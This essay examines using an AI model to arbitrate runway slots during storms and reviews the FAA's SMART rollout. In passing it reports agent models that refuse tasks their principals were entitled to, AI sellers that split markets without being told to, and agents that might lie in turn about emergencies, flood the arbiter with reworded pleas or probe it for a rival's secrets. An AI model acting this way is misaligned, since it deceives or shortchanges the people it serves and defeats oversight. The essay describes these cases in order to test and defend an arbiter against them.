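During a storm, an arbiter forecasts how many aircraft the runways can take, computes who gets which slot under the agreed rule, and judges unforeseen cases that the rule does not cover. An AI model could help with all three tasks, but the risks differ enough that the principals should decide about each one separately.

### Forecasting the shortage

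A better weather forecast helps nearly everyone. If a model can predict at noon that a storm will clear at four instead of five, the FAA can release short-haul flights an hour sooner without taking a slot from any airline. The airlines can check the forecast against the weather the next day. But a forecast that is too pessimistic still mostly delays short-haul flights.

Forecasts about individual claimants are riskier. *LLM4Delay* (2025) adapts a language model to predict flight delays. Before airline A reports the fault, an arbiter with such a tool might predict that A2 will miss its 12:08 slot. Sending A2 to the back of the queue on that basis would bring back the double penalty, and A2 might not even be late. The arbiter would do better to ask airline A whether it still needs the slot, and to run compression if it doesn't.

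A model will also make better predictions about some claimants than others. An airline with ten years of flights at an airport has left far more data than one that arrived last spring. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) warn that such gaps can make prediction-based allocations very unbalanced. They also show that forcing a predictor to meet some definitions of fairness can reduce its usefulness without limit, though their version of proportional fairness keeps the loss bounded.

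*Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) combines prediction and allocation in one method. An arbiter that did this should still log its forecast separately. Otherwise an airline with a long delay can't tell whether the weather model or the ranking rule caused it.

### Computing the allocation

A few lines of ordinary code can carry out ration-by-schedule and give the same answer every time. A language model that assigned the slots itself could at best match that code, and might make mistakes. The model is more useful before the calculation, for turning airlines' messages into entries the code can read, and afterward, for explaining to an airline why its flight got the 12:16 slot.

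The model could be given a goal instead of a rule, such as sharing the slots fairly without wasting any. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on a task of this kind. Each model handed out questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller AI models of unequal ability, over about 100 rounds. Sending every question to the most able recipients produced the most correct answers for the money, but left the others with nothing to do. The score multiplied efficiency by equality, so a model could not do well by ignoring either.

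A simple rule that gave each question to whichever recipient had received the fewest so far scored 36.46, higher than all 20 models. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 30.13, and GPT-5 came last with 17.97. Picking recipients at random scored 27.63, better than 15 of the models. Most models concentrated the work on a few recipients. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, the models scored between 0.42 and 0.64 for equality, compared with 0.82 for random choice.

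The models saw only their three latest turns, which may have handicapped them, and newer models may do better. Still, general ability was a poor guide to performance in this test. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the leaders on a popular chatbot ranking but finished 13th and 19th here.

Small changes to the instructions also shifted the shares. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening ten of the models with penalties for inequality raised their equality scores by 0.08 on average, and promising rewards had about the same effect. Whoever set up the model made these threats and promises. The recipients were anonymous and could not plead for more work, so the experiment doesn't show how an arbiter would respond to rivals who can.

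Principals can't assume that a model shares their idea of fairness, either. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same questions that 150 people had answered about dividing treasure among four pirates. The seven main models agreed with their human counterparts on 55 to 67% of answers, and the more advanced ones were no closer. Three models' written reasoning showed that the wording of the question largely determined which standard they applied. When every pirate's share was visible, the models' reasoning focused on their own payoff if they were offered a swap. If they were asked whether their share was acceptable, it focused on whether the share was proportional or whether they would prefer another pirate's. Each model judged a share as its recipient, so the study doesn't show how a model would divide things among others.

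### A published rule or discretion

If the model only runs a published rule, airlines gain nothing by trying to persuade it, and any airline can check the result by running the same code on the same timetable. If the model has discretion, a good enough story can change the order of priority, which gives airlines a reason to try to persuade it.

But a timetable doesn't show what is on board. Suppose C2 carries an organ for transplant and must land by 12:15, but schedule order gives it the 12:20 slot. Airline C can swap it with C1, which has the 12:12 slot. If C2 belonged to a charter company with no other flight, only the arbiter could give it an earlier slot, and another airline's flight would have to wait.

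A stranded crew makes a weaker case. Suppose a crew must land by 12:15 or run out of legal working hours, which would force its airline to cancel a departure. Airlines suffer many losses like this in every storm. To pick out the worst, the arbiter would need the cost reports that Schummer and Abizada showed it could not trust. The airline can instead use its own slots, make a conditional offer, or spend credits if the system has them, none of which requires telling the arbiter about the crew.

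The rule can cover medical flights. The principals could agree in advance that a flight listed on a hospital's transplant request lands first, and the arbiter could check the hospital's records the next day. The arbiter would need to use judgment only for cases the rule doesn't cover, such as a charter bringing the surgeons instead of the organ. After each such case, the principals could decide whether to add it to the rule.

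In these cases, the model can establish the facts without making the decision. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested this division of labor on invented cases from ten fields, including hiring, lending and medicine. They presented each case twice, changing only a detail that should not matter, and counted how often the decision changed. Across 11 models, the decision changed in 2.2% of cases when they altered names or other signs of identity, 5.0% when they rephrased the same facts, and 5.8% when they altered the prestige of a source. In finance, altering the source's prestige changed 22.6% of decisions.

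Next, they had the models only extract the facts and used a fixed scoring rule to make the decision. This reduced changed decisions by a median of 49% across nine models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell from 5.3% to 0.2%, but for GPT-5.2 it rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted the facts inconsistently. The method also fails when the scoring rule omits the fact that matters, as with the surgeons.

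Both approaches need safeguards. If the arbiter follows a published rule, it should fix the version before the storm, so that nobody can adjust it once the losers are known. A named person should be able to suspend the rule if an input is plainly wrong, such as a landing rate for a closed runway. If the arbiter has discretion, the principals should cap the number of exceptions and have the arbiter record a reason for each. An airline should also have to use its own slots before asking for a rival's. If the arbiter hasn't decided by the time a flight must leave, schedule order should apply.

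### When the claimants are AI agents

A software agent can write a thousand pleas with almost no effort and learn which wording works, whereas a dispatcher who phones in a plea spends time on it and risks becoming known for exaggeration.

Words that carry no information can affect what language models do. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compared how a countdown and a repeated reminder to act with urgency affected negotiations between AI agents. The reminder led to more deals, although it didn't include the time left. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 changed its financial advice in response to invented endorsements and urgent language, even though it had the client's real constraints.

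Huang and colleagues built 10,298 training and test examples, covering both manipulation of this kind and the leaking of a client's secrets. Training on them raised the accuracy of small models' decisions by up to 29 percentage points. But the manipulative texts were fixed in advance, while rival airlines' agents would keep looking for new ones. Each agent also served only one client, so the study doesn't test an arbiter that receives emotional pleas from several clients at once.

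Repeated attempts make even a small weakness serious. Suppose, for illustration, that a false plea has a 2% chance of success and each rewording gets a fresh chance. An agent that tries 100 versions will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%.

The arbiter should therefore accept one plea per claim, submitted on a form with fixed fields, and treat a reworded plea as the same plea. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) expects that agents may flood communication channels to get ahead of others. Any limit on pleas has to apply to each principal rather than to each agent.

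Probing can also expose a rival's secrets. Suppose an arbiter ranks flights by reported cost and answers hypothetical questions. An agent could ask, "Would I get 12:08 if I claimed $50 a minute?" If it halves the range after each answer, it can find a rival's claim between $1 and $100 to the nearest dollar in seven questions. The arbiter can prevent this by refusing hypotheticals and accepting a single binding report, but some information still leaks. In the earlier Vickrey-Clarke-Groves example, Y's airline paid $480 for a 12-minute advantage, so it could work out that X's airline had claimed $40 a minute.

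Models leak more information in conversation. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models guard confidential records while several users asked for them, some falsely claiming authority. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 99.9, but it scored only 60.4 for helping users who were entitled to the information.

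*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* found a similar trade-off in agents that each bargained for one principal against a simulated opponent. Nine of 13 models failed their principal in at most about 20% of trials. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing things the principal was entitled to ask for. Neither better instructions nor further training produced a model that rarely leaked and also rarely refused. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model serving both United and Southwest can keep United's secrets from Southwest.

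An arbiter can avoid much of this trade-off by limiting the information the model receives. If a separate session handles each airline and ordinary code combines the sessions' reports, the Southwest session has no United information to leak. Yang and colleagues likewise favor checking permissions outside the model over relying on the instructions it is given.

Agents may also make the same choice without communicating. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each to submit to either of two servers. One server, which had failed and then recovered, could take six jobs a round, and the other could take two. In one test, nine jobs were left when the agents saw proof that the larger server was working again. In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 in which the agents also knew how the server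 could recover, every agent chose the larger server, so six jobs got through instead of a possible eight and the smaller server went unused.

In two other models, requests spread out when each agent was given a different number, with no instruction on how to use it. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also found that agents crowd a limited resource at the same moments, partly because they draw the same patterns from a short history. In the server experiment, nobody assigned places, and the servers chose jobs at random when too many arrived. An arbiter that assigns slots would prevent this crowding, but if the agents all ran on the same model, it would still receive the same plea from many of them at once and might mistake their agreement for independent evidence.

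Deliberate coordination is harder to rule out. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents selling in the same markets divided those markets among themselves without being told to. Airlines' agents could similarly take turns claiming an emergency. No single airline would then look dishonest, so the arbiter would have to look for patterns across airlines.

### Rivals of equal rank

Most research on serving several people at once assumes that somebody has already ranked them. In one of the tests by Yang and colleagues, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it, and the right answer is to obey the executive. The models were less accurate when users disagreed, even though the ranks were supplied. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when the users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier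 Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, test as many as 12 ranks in 853 tasks, and they also supply the ranks.

United and Frontier have no such ranks. In the closest test, Yang and colleagues asked models to schedule a meeting for people who counted equally. The best model succeeded in 80% of cases, but success meant finding a time that suited every required person, so the model never had to decide who would lose out.

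Coordination protocols set the procedure for handling conflicts between agents. Under MPAC, the protocol from Qian and colleagues, agents declare what they plan to do, a coordinator reports any overlaps, and a log records who settled each dispute. In a trial with three agents reviewing code, coordination took 3 seconds under MPAC and 69 seconds when a person passed work between the agents. The log would help an airline challenge a decision. But MPAC specifies who may resolve a conflict without giving a rule for which claim should win, and each agent sets the priority of its own plan. The trial measured speed, so it doesn't show whether an arbiter using the protocol would decide fairly or resist false claims.

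### Testing the arbiter

The principals can test an arbiter on logged cases before they rely on it, and again whenever its model changes. The simplest test is to swap the claimants' names. The tester gives the arbiter a case in which United and Frontier both want a slot, then presents it again with only the names exchanged. An arbiter that ignores names picks the same claim both times, so if the same airline's name wins twice, the arbiter has failed the test.

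Some changes will be random, but random changes should favor each name equally. The tester therefore compares *p*, the share of pairs in which United's name wins twice, with *q*, the share in which Frontier's does. The number of pairs needed is approximately

*n* = [1.96 √(*p* + *q*) + 0.84 √(*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²)]² / (*p* − *q*)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the bias and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no bias. The figures below are illustrative and based on the assumption that the winning claim changes in 12% of pairs.

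| United's name wins twice | Frontier's name wins twice | United's share of all decisions | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 54% | about 145 |
| 8% | 4% | 52% | about 590 |
| 7% | 5% | 51% | about 2,350 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. Suppose a tester runs 600 pairs, and United's name wins both runs in 48 of them and Frontier's wins both in 24. Without any bias, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the arbiter has failed. The standard is stricter for a published rule in code, because even one result that changes when the names are swapped means there is a bug.

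Counting the changes without looking at their direction can miss a bias. Basu and Chakraborty found that trivial edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, changed about 5% of decisions, and treated that rate as noise. Six changes in 300 pairs, or 2%, would be well below it. But if all six favored United, that would suggest bias, because without bias six changes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time.

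An arbiter that always chose the first claim listed would pass the name test perfectly, because the same claim would win both times. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested 12 models that choose from a fixed set of answers, and found that reversing two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. The tester should therefore run every pair again with the claims in the opposite order. For 590 cases, that makes 2,360 decisions.

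A flight number or a hub can also identify an airline, so the tester has to change those as well as the name and then find out which one matters. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) did this for emergency room triage, using 9,346 paired cases. It changed patients' names and genders together and then separately, while keeping the symptoms and medical history the same. Large tests of this kind can reveal patterns that small ones miss. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues that presented 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. All nine models tested recommended different care for some groups of patients with identical symptoms.

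The second test replays a case with one false report and measures what the liar gains. Suppose C falsely says that C2 carries a transplant organ, and the arbiter responds by moving C2 up to 12:12 and pushing C1 and B2 back one slot each.

| Flight | Due | Slot if C is honest (delay) | Slot if the arbiter believes C (delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 12:06 | 12:12 (6 min) | 12:16 (10 min) |
| B2 | 12:08 | 12:16 (8 min) | 12:20 (12 min) |
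| C2 | 12:10 | 12:20 (10 min) | 12:12 (2 min) |

The lie cuts C's total delay from 16 minutes to 12 and raises B's from 10 to 14. C could have landed C2 at 12:12 honestly by swapping its own flights, but C1 would then have waited until 12:20. If the arbiter had made C use its own slots first, C would have gained nothing by lying.

The same calculation shows how large a penalty has to be. If the arbiter checks one emergency claim in five against hospital records, a liar who gains four minutes must lose more than 20 minutes of priority in later storms when caught. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, analyzes how an agent's future treatment can give it a reason to report honestly today. A tester should have an AI agent search for the lie that would benefit a claimant most, since real claimants will do the same, and should also try false reports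 from two airlines at once to see whether they can gain by colluding.

The third test tracks each principal's total delay over many storms and compares it with what the published rule would have given, since airlines with later flights wait longer even if the arbiter makes no mistakes. Suppose exceptions and errors typically move an airline's total by 30 minutes either way in each program. Over 36 programs, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 30 × √36 = 180 minutes, so a gap of 400 minutes would be a good reason to investigate. *Credit Fairness* (2026) builds the running total into the allocation itself, with a guaranteed minimum for what each participant has received so far.

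Finally, the principals can count the appeals that succeed, but that number is hard to interpret alone. A low success rate may mean that the arbiter is usually right or that agents appeal everything. Reviewers should therefore also examine a random sample of unappealed decisions, without being told which decisions were appealed. If they would overturn 20% of the appealed decisions and 3% of the others, airlines are finding most of the worst mistakes. If the two rates are close, appeals are not much help in finding errors, and the reviewers will have to look for them.

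## Getting participants to accept the allocation

An arbiter that passes its audits still needs principals who report honestly to it and abide by its decisions. The FAA has sought the airlines' cooperation three times. Airlines have worked under collaborative decision making (CDM) since the 1990s, but they helped defeat the New York slot auctions before anyone could bid. Since September 2026, airlines and air traffic controllers have been getting used to SMART, an AI tool that recommends ways around congestion.

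### Compliance, acceptance and legitimacy

*Compliance* means participants do what the allocation requires. *Acceptance* means they would keep the arrangement if they were free to drop it. An arbiter has *legitimacy* if participants agree it has the right to decide, even when they think it decided wrongly.

| | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Participants follow the rule when someone would stop them breaking it | They follow it when they could break it unnoticed |
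| Acceptance | Public praise, or honest reports under a rule that rewards honesty | They vote to keep the rule, or stay when they have somewhere else to go |
| Legitimacy | Few complaints | Losers dispute a decision but carry it out, and don't dispute the arbiter's right to make it |

In the six-flight timetable, ration-by-schedule (RBS) makes airline C's flights wait 16 minutes and airline A's wait 4. C will hold its aircraft at the gate for as long as the FAA tells it to, whatever it thinks of the rule, because controllers won't let them leave sooner.

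Honest reporting has a similar weakness as evidence that C accepts RBS. Because compression rewards it, C would report a cancelled flight promptly even if it opposed RBS. A good rule rewards honest reporting, which makes such reporting less useful as a sign of approval. To learn whether C accepts the rule, the FAA would have to offer it a real choice, such as a vote between RBS and rotation.

An arbiter's legitimacy is easiest to judge from how the losers object. United thought the FAA had picked the wrong season as the baseline for its cuts at O'Hare, but it did not deny that the agency could make cuts. The FAA could have met that objection by changing the baseline. Opponents of the 2008 auctions argued that the FAA had no power to sell slots at all, so no change to the bidding rules would have answered them.

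Participants can accept an arbiter without considering it legitimate. A research team might use a cluster's AI scheduler because it works well, while thinking that the cluster's owner has no right to rank other people's research. That team will probably leave the first time it loses something important.

### How CDM won airlines over

Before CDM, the FAA ran ground delay programs without involving the airlines, and Ball and colleagues blame this exclusion for "a breakdown of communication and cooperation". Airlines withheld information that could lose them slots. The programs were poor as a result, which gave the airlines no reason to help.

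The FAA and the airlines resolved this in stages. The 1993 experiment and 1994 exercises gave both sides some evidence that shared data would cut delays, before either had to change how it worked. Traffic managers from the airlines and the agency then played through shortages under proposed rules. In January 1998 the FAA began testing the new procedures at San Francisco and Newark, and later that year it extended them nationwide.

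A dispatcher who has spent a day of war games trying to beat a rule, and has watched rivals try, knows fairly well how the rule will treat a real airline on a bad afternoon, which a briefing can't teach. Ball and colleagues think that RBS and compression emerged from these sessions as "consensus concepts for fair allocation". They also point out a drawback: the parties agreed on two specific procedures and not on a general principle. When the FAA wanted to ration airspace as well as runways, it could not simply apply the earlier agreement.

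According to Ball and colleagues, CDM first gave airlines a reason to send current data. Airlines then took more part in decisions, trust grew, and better understanding led to still better data, including what airlines intended to do next. An AI arbiter may therefore not need its principals' trust at the start, but it does need a rule under which even the first honest report doesn't harm the sender.

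It also helps if the change leaves nobody worse off, though whether it does depends on the baseline. Suppose A2 has a fault and cannot land until 12:12. If A reported this honestly under the old rule, C's flights waited only 8 minutes in total. Under RBS with compression they wait 12, so on paper C is 4 minutes worse off.

But airlines often kept quiet about faults under the old rule. If A had said nothing, the 12:08 slot would have gone unused, and C's flights would have kept their slots at 12:12 and 12:20 and waited at least 16 minutes. Compared with that, C gains 4 minutes under the reform. C would see this in a war game, because the other players would conceal their faults as they did in real storms. A calculation based on honest reports would have turned C against the reform.

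Giving airlines control over their slots made the FAA's decisions easier to accept because there were fewer of them. If C2 waits 10 minutes because airline C chose to land C1 first, C can blame only itself. The FAA has to defend only the division of slots among airlines, which is mostly determined by a published timetable.

Savings probably helped to keep airlines in the program, but the dollar figures are uncertain. Schummer and Vohra cite an estimate of $65 million a year for 1998 and 1999. Any such estimate depends on how long flights would have waited under the old procedures and what a minute of waiting cost, and nobody can observe either directly. The FAA's later figures for Adaptive Compression, 1.1 million minutes and $27 million, work out at about $25 a minute. At that rate, $65 million a year would mean about 2.6 million minutes. At $50 a minute, it would mean half as many.

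These savings also came after the airlines had agreed to the new rules, so they can't explain why the airlines agreed. And an airline cares more about its own share than the national total. When B cancels B1 in the six-flight timetable, compression saves A 4 minutes, B 8 and C 4. Each airline can see its own gain in its records without relying on an industry-wide estimate.

### Who had less say

The consensus in the war games was among traffic managers from airlines and the FAA, and no one represented passengers. Ball and colleagues accept that one could argue for putting passengers ahead of aircraft, but they answer that airlines know more about their customers than the FAA does and are best placed to look after them.

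That is a good answer to who has the information, but it leaves open whose interests count. In the earlier example, C landed the aircraft with 300 passengers before the one with 60. If the 60 had held expensive tickets, C might have reversed the order, and RBS would have allowed it. The 300 would have learned only that weather had delayed their flight. They couldn't have appealed, though they could have chosen another airline next time.

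Small operators had a different problem, because an airline with a single flight gains little from controlling its own slots. Meeting the data-sharing criteria for CDM membership presumably also takes a larger share of the budget at a company with three aircraft than at United. Business aviation, at least, has an association to represent it.

An AI arbiter for a computing cluster could easily repeat this pattern. For example, the heads of the five largest teams might agree on a rule, and the arbiter's designers might then report that users had approved it. A student who runs one job a month wouldn't know about the rule until that job failed to run. The designers should at least record who took part, and test the rule on the claims of users who didn't.

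### SMART before its launch

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) started inside the FAA, whereas CDM grew out of joint exercises. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reported that the agency was "quietly" developing the tool and that its administrator, Bryan Bedford, was personally leading the work. Three companies competed to build it. In April, an executive at one of them, Thales, said the FAA hoped to predict conditions from six months to a few hours ahead, according to Flying Magazine's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026).

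On June 22, 2026, the FAA awarded the contract, worth $875 million over 12 years, to another of the three, Air Space Intelligence. According to the agency's press release, FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the company will supply two linked systems. One, Flow Management Data and Services, will be the new backbone of the Command Center, where managers will use it to adjust flight schedules and routes. The other, SMART, will add predictions so that the FAA can deal with conflicts before aircraft leave.

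The FAA also runs ground delay programs from the Command Center. So although SMART only advises, the same supplier is building the system behind binding decisions. The company's chief executive said in the release that its technology was already helping "major airlines". That experience is useful, but if the software ever ranked flights, an airline that wasn't a customer might reasonably ask whether its rivals understood the ranking better than it did.

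Airlines publicly supported SMART from the start. Chris Sununu, head of the trade group Airlines for America, called it "an encouraging step forward" in June and said airlines were coordinating closely with the FAA. Bedford met the chief executives of the big carriers on September 10. Afterward, United's Scott Kirby said SMART could significantly reduce delays and cancellations in bad weather, according to the Reuters report *US FAA head meets with airline CEOS* (Shepardson, 2026).

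But eight days later, Politico reported that after about three months of near-weekly meetings, airlines still did not know whether they could opt out, whether controllers would use the tool themselves, or whether airline staff would need training. Some feared that the FAA would use it to clear bottlenecks by canceling and rescheduling more flights. This account comes from Raw Story's summary of the report, *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026).

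The public praise and the private alarm may both have been sincere. An airline can like the idea of better forecasts and still worry about who will act on them. But the FAA also decides how many flights these companies may operate at Newark and O'Hare, so their chief executives have a reason to be polite, and praise in the agency's own press release is weak evidence of acceptance.

The FAA's descriptions of the system had added to the alarm. In June, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to "fundamentally reshape how the airspace is managed", and in August Bedford called the system "transformational". For three months, nobody could tell airlines what was about to change, which they would want to know when planning their winter timetables.

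The airlines calmed down because officials told them, in the week before Politico's report, that the FAA would use SMART in only a limited way at first. *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool* (LampLighter, 2026) reposted the relevant passages from Politico. One industry official expected no new procedures for controllers or airlines, because SMART would only suggest alternative routes, which the FAA would pass on through its existing channels. The FAA had not answered the airlines' questions about opting out, but those questions mattered much less once it had narrowed the tool's role.

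### Washington, then the whole country

The FAA began using SMART on September 21 in the airspace around Washington, which serves Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. The tool combines 200 streams of data to produce its recommendations, according to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. FAA staff review each recommendation, and the leaders of local air traffic facilities can accept or decline it. Belmore (2026) reported in *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool* that the heads of United, Delta, American and Southwest praised the system in the agency's announcement.

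Don Beyer, the congressman whose district includes Reagan National, said controllers had been less involved than airlines. He said he had learned on launch day that nobody had consulted controllers about the design or trained them on the tool. He asked the FAA to suspend the tool until controllers had given feedback and independent tests had shown it was safe.

The controllers' union, NATCA, had made a broader demand in July. Its president, Nick Daniels, said on joining an industry group that the people who run the system "must have a seat at the table" as the FAA modernizes it (NATCA, 2026). He was speaking about modernization in general. Beyer and other lawmakers made the specific charge that the FAA left controllers out of SMART.

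Some of Beyer's worries eased after what he called "a good conversation" with Bedford (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later, he still joined 24 other lawmakers in asking the FAA to pause the tool, in a letter dated October 9 (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had heard from several sources that frontline safety staff got a few days' notice or none, and they had seen no safety evaluation.

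Several of their questions would suit any AI arbiter:

- How much weight should staff give a recommendation compared with other information?
- Can a controller override one after the facility's leaders have accepted it, and does anyone record the override?
- Who will judge the 90-day trial, and by what measures?
- Did the FAA consult the union, the airports and the airlines, and what did they say?

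The FAA's assurances do not fully answer the second question. According to The New York Times, quoted in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026), "controllers can choose to heed or ignore" the recommendations. But the FAA's own description gives that choice to the leaders of each facility. The two versions lead to different results if a manager accepts a suggestion that the controller on duty thinks is unwise.

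The lawmakers asked for answers by October 19. The FAA told a newspaper that it was still testing SMART, training employees and assessing the program, according to Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*. Duffy responded by playing down the tool on television on October 13. He called it essentially "dumb AI" and said controllers would always control the airspace, according to *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

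*FAA Administrator*, a brief from the aviation research firm CAPA, reports that Bedford addressed the airlines' fear a week later. He said SMART was not intended to "nationalise" their schedules, and that the FAA would use it to give airlines recommendations about their own schedules and reduce conflicts between flights. This assurance about intent would bind the agency more firmly if the FAA put in writing that an airline could decline a recommendation and keep its place in every later queue.

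On November 10, the fiftieth day of a planned 90-day trial, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 centers that handle aircraft between airports. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the announcement left the lawmakers' questions about testing and training unanswered. The FAA may have seen no point in waiting because the results were good. But a trial period also gives doubters a date by which they will see the evidence, and expanding early takes that away.

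### What 180 reroutes amount to

The FAA's evidence so far is that SMART helped reroute 180 flights, or between three and four a day, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The total time saved was 1,800 minutes. At Denver on July 29, when the average delay was 78 minutes, 23 flights would have accumulated about that much delay. A limited trial could not be expected to save much more, and even a small saving is worthwhile.

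The number of suggestions adopted doesn't measure acceptance unless we also know how many SMART made. Adopting 180 of 200 would indicate that staff found it useful, but adopting 180 of 2,000 would mean they turned down 91%. Even a high adoption rate could mislead, because a facility that accepts every suggestion may have stopped checking them. The lawmakers cited research showing that people rely too much on automated advice, particularly when they are overworked, and the FAA is short of controllers.

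The agency could test whether staff accept suggestions because they trust them or because they are tired. Reviewers could mix a few deliberately poor routes into a training exercise and count how many the staff reject at quiet and busy times. If staff reject 90% when it is quiet and 50% when it is busy, their acceptance on busy days is weak evidence that they think the routes are good.

A more basic limit is that SMART, as deployed, recommends routes and schedule changes but does not ration arrival slots. RBS still sets the order in a ground delay program. A pilot who takes a suggested route and lands ten minutes sooner benefits, usually without any loss to another airline. We can therefore learn from airlines' willingness to take such advice whether they will accept an AI adviser, but not whether C would accept an AI's decision to put its flights behind A's.

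Schedule recommendations would come closer to that test. The FAA says in its fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* that SMART will help it and the airlines "agree on the most efficient routes and departure times". It also expects the tool to create capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and air taxis, which incumbent airlines may not welcome.

Airlines will be less willing to agree when the benefit goes to somebody else. Suppose airlines A, B and C each have a flight due at noon, and moving any one of them would delay its airline by 5 minutes and save the other two airlines 4 minutes each. Moving one flight saves 3 minutes overall, but every airline would rather that a rival moved. If SMART sends the suggestion to C and C is free to decline, C probably will. If the FAA then gives C a worse slot in the next storm because it refused, C was not really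 free to decline.

An arbiter could keep its advice voluntary and still get some of these gains by linking its requests. C would agree to move today if A and B agreed to move on the next two occasions, with software enforcing the deal. Slot-credit substitution is already similar in that an airline gives up its slot only if the whole exchange goes through.

### Experiments on dividing things by algorithm

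Laboratory experiments can make people lose out in an allocation, which SMART has not yet done. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, studied groups that divided things among their members using algorithms with mathematical proofs of fairness. In the first of two studies, 30% of participants still thought the result was less than fair to themselves, and 36% thought it was less than fair to the group.

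Some participants had a different idea of fairness from the one in the proof, or wanted to be generous in a way the algorithm did not allow. Others had trouble turning their preferences into numbers. In the second study, participants judged the algorithm's divisions to be less fair than those that groups reached by discussion, though this depended on how much power they had within the group and how much programming they knew.

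Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) tried to fix this in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, a laboratory study on dividing goods. They told participants which fairness standard the algorithm met, showed them how the result followed from everyone's stated preferences, and then let the group adjust it. Explaining the standard did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Showing the derivation raised fairness ratings for some people and lowered them for others. Letting the group adjust the result raised ratings across participants.

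Even an accurate explanation can make a participant angrier. If the FAA showed C the full six-flight table, C would learn that it was waiting four times as long as A, and would be angrier as a result. An arbiter should probably explain its decisions anyway, because principals need the information to catch mistakes, but it should not count on explanations to make losers content.

The benefit of letting people adjust the outcome fits well with CDM, where airlines rearrange their slots after the FAA has divided them. However, the groups in the experiment could redistribute goods among all their members, while an airline can move only its own flights unless a rival agrees. Laboratory ratings of fairness also don't establish whether someone would stay in a scheme for years. The participants had much less at stake than an airline with a hub to run, and they had not spent fifty years in dispute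 with one another.

### Six possible conditions

These cases and experiments suggest six things that might make principals accept an allocation: a say in the rule, a promise that nobody ends up worse off than before, control over their own share, reasons for the decision, a right of appeal, and a way out. The table compares the FAA's three attempts.

| Condition | CDM | SMART, to November 2026 | New York auctions, 2008 |
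|---|---|---|---|
| Voice in the rule | Airlines tested it in war games | Near-weekly meetings for airlines; none for controllers, according to Beyer | Public comments, mostly hostile |
| No worse off than before | Mostly met | Probably met, while it only advises | Not met for large incumbents |
| Control over one's own share | Yes | Promised for schedules, but not spelled out | Incumbents could choose half of the slots they gave up |
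| Reasons | Anyone can recompute the order from the timetable | Lawmakers have seen no test reports | A long published explanation |
| Appeal | Working groups can revise the rule, but too late for today's flight | Facility leaders can decline; later overrides are unclear | Bid protests and a federal court |
| Exit | None from a ground delay program | Airlines did not know in September | Only by giving up flights at the airport |

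Consulting participants seems to do more to win their acceptance when their comments can change the outcome. The FAA invited comments on the auctions, received mostly objections, and went ahead. With SMART, airlines had many meetings but got few answers. In the war games, by contrast, a traffic manager who found a flaw in a rule could show everyone the result. An AI arbiter's designers could publish the objections they received and what they changed in response, so that the principals can see whether their objections had any effect.

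The FAA explained at length why it wanted the auctions and answered its critics point by point, but this was not enough to save them. RBS needs less explaining because an airline can check it. If C asks why C2 got 12:20, the arbiter can reply that giving C2 an earlier slot would have made some other flight wait longer than C2 does now. Ball and colleagues relate this to the economist Peyton Young's general test of fairness, under which an allocation is equitable if no transfer from a less deserving claimant to a more deserving one is justified. C may still prefer a standard that compares airlines, but it can then bring a precise objection to the next review.

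Appeals worked very well for the airlines in 2008, which is partly why there were no auctions. They may work less well during a storm. If an appeal takes two hours, the disputed landing time will have passed, and the arbiter can only correct the running totals or pay compensation. It would therefore need both a quick check for plain errors, such as a wrong scheduled time, and a slower review of the rule itself.

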